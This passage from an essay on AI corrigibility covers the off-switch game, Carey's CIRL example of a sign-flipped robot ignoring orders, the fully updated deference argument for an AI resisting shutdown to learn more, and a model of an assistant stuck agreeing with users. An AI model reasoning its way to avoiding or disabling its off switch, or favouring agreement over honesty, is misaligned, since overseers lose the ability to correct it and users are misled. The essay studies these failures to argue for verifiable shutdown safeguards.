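where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′ is its slope. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if people overruled its best guess at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

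Systems that estimate β can misread a low value. In the off-switch game, a low β means that the person chooses badly, so the robot has less reason to listen. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds the same pattern in games with several agents. But when β measures confidence in the model, a low value means that the system may be wrong, which is a reason to listen more. With r fixed at +1 or −1, the hundred lunches give β = 0. A system that took this as a fact about the person would treat their answers as random and never ask. Developers who use β to detect a wrong model should therefore not also use it to decide how much a person's objections count.

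A designer also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When the error removes the reason to stop

The off-switch results assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general form of these games, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 half of the time and −50 the other half. The person knows which case applies and gives the robot orders.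 But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both numbers are greater than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games. That averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the other games can make up.

Carey then adds an off switch in several ways:

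| How the robot treats the switch | Average result for the person |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey | A loss, whatever they order |
| It must obey | A gain of 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can avoid places where the switch works | A loss |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Zero, because working robots shut down too |
| The same, with a reward equal to what it would expect from continuing | A gain if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, a loss if it pays a little |

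Carey also describes an error that the test by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one. While it watches the person choose the good action, it predicts every order correctly. It therefore passes the test and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore that order indefinitely.

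These examples don't contradict the theorems, which assume correct beliefs. A defender can also say that a bug could defeat any safety method, and that a robot that considered the possibility of a reversed sign could learn from the orders. Carey replies that such a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take too much computation. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey leaves open how to achieve this but thinks it seems quite feasible. The argument for a separate module is convincing, because checking a few lines of code is easier than checking a model of human values.

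### After the learner has learned all it can

A more general objection applies even without a bug. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a site about AI alignment, argues that uncertainty makes an AI accept correction only while it has more to learn. Suppose an AI considers three utility functions, and rules one out when it sees its programmers reach for the off switch. Its best compromise between the other two scores 40 under either. People left to themselves would score 60 under whichever is right, so the AI prefers to let them switch it off. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

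The AI may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one for a score of 90. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a version of this problem in its conclusion, where a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

The AI defers to people because it expects them to act on the right function, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about which function that is. An AI that believed it could not learn this by watching people would therefore lose its reason to defer. If it could never resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the possible functions and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

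Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an AI becomes certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers gave the better ones zero probability. He added that continuing to observe is also an action that people might have reasons to forbid, so an AI would ask permission unless it knew that observing was harmless. He also argued that if the AI's final function were only 0.1% wrong, people would probably still do much better than by their own efforts.

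Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from human values. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce an AI that doesn't need correction, which is different from one that accepts it. The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

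The work on misspecification supports Yudkowsky on that narrow point. The pooled lunch learner is still uncertain, but it values an answer at 0.08 and stops asking, even though its estimate is wrong by 1.39. Russell's 0.1% is also hard to rely on, because a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. To resist correction, a system would also need to foresee that it will learn more, be able to avoid the switch, and plan on the basis of both. A lunch service cannot do this. For a system that can, an uncertain reward function is not a sufficient safeguard, so Carey's separate module, or an equivalent, becomes more important.

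### How acting on a wrong model can preserve it

So far the data have come from people whose choices did not depend on the system, but once the system acts, it partly determines what it will observe. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can entrench a wrong model. In the paper's example, an assistant can either agree with users or tell them the truth, and it learns from their approval. Its model assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who like both.

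Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An assistant that always agrees observes 60% approval and sets θ to 0.6. It then expects only 40% approval for honesty, so it keeps agreeing and never finds out that honesty would earn more approval. An assistant that starts out honest sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. The assistant's final behaviour therefore depends on how it started, whereas with a correct model it would end up honest either way.

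If users approve of both agreement and honesty less than half of the time, the assistant never settles on either. With 30% approval for agreement and 40% for honesty, each behaviour gets less approval than the assistant expected, which makes the other look better, so it switches back and forth. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the patterns the team had predicted. The proof covers only this very simple model of users, so it shows that entrenchment can happen but not how common it is.

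A lunch service could get stuck in the same way. If it learned only from counter orders and then delivered doughnuts every day without asking, the person would stop placing orders, and the service would never see what they choose in the morning. Asking on randomly chosen days, including days when the service is confident, would continue to provide that evidence.

The service would also need to examine the evidence without relying on the model it doubts. In the first example, the assistant would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before its estimate of θ fell below one half. But a tester who compared the two approval rates directly would probably see the difference after a few dozen honest answers.
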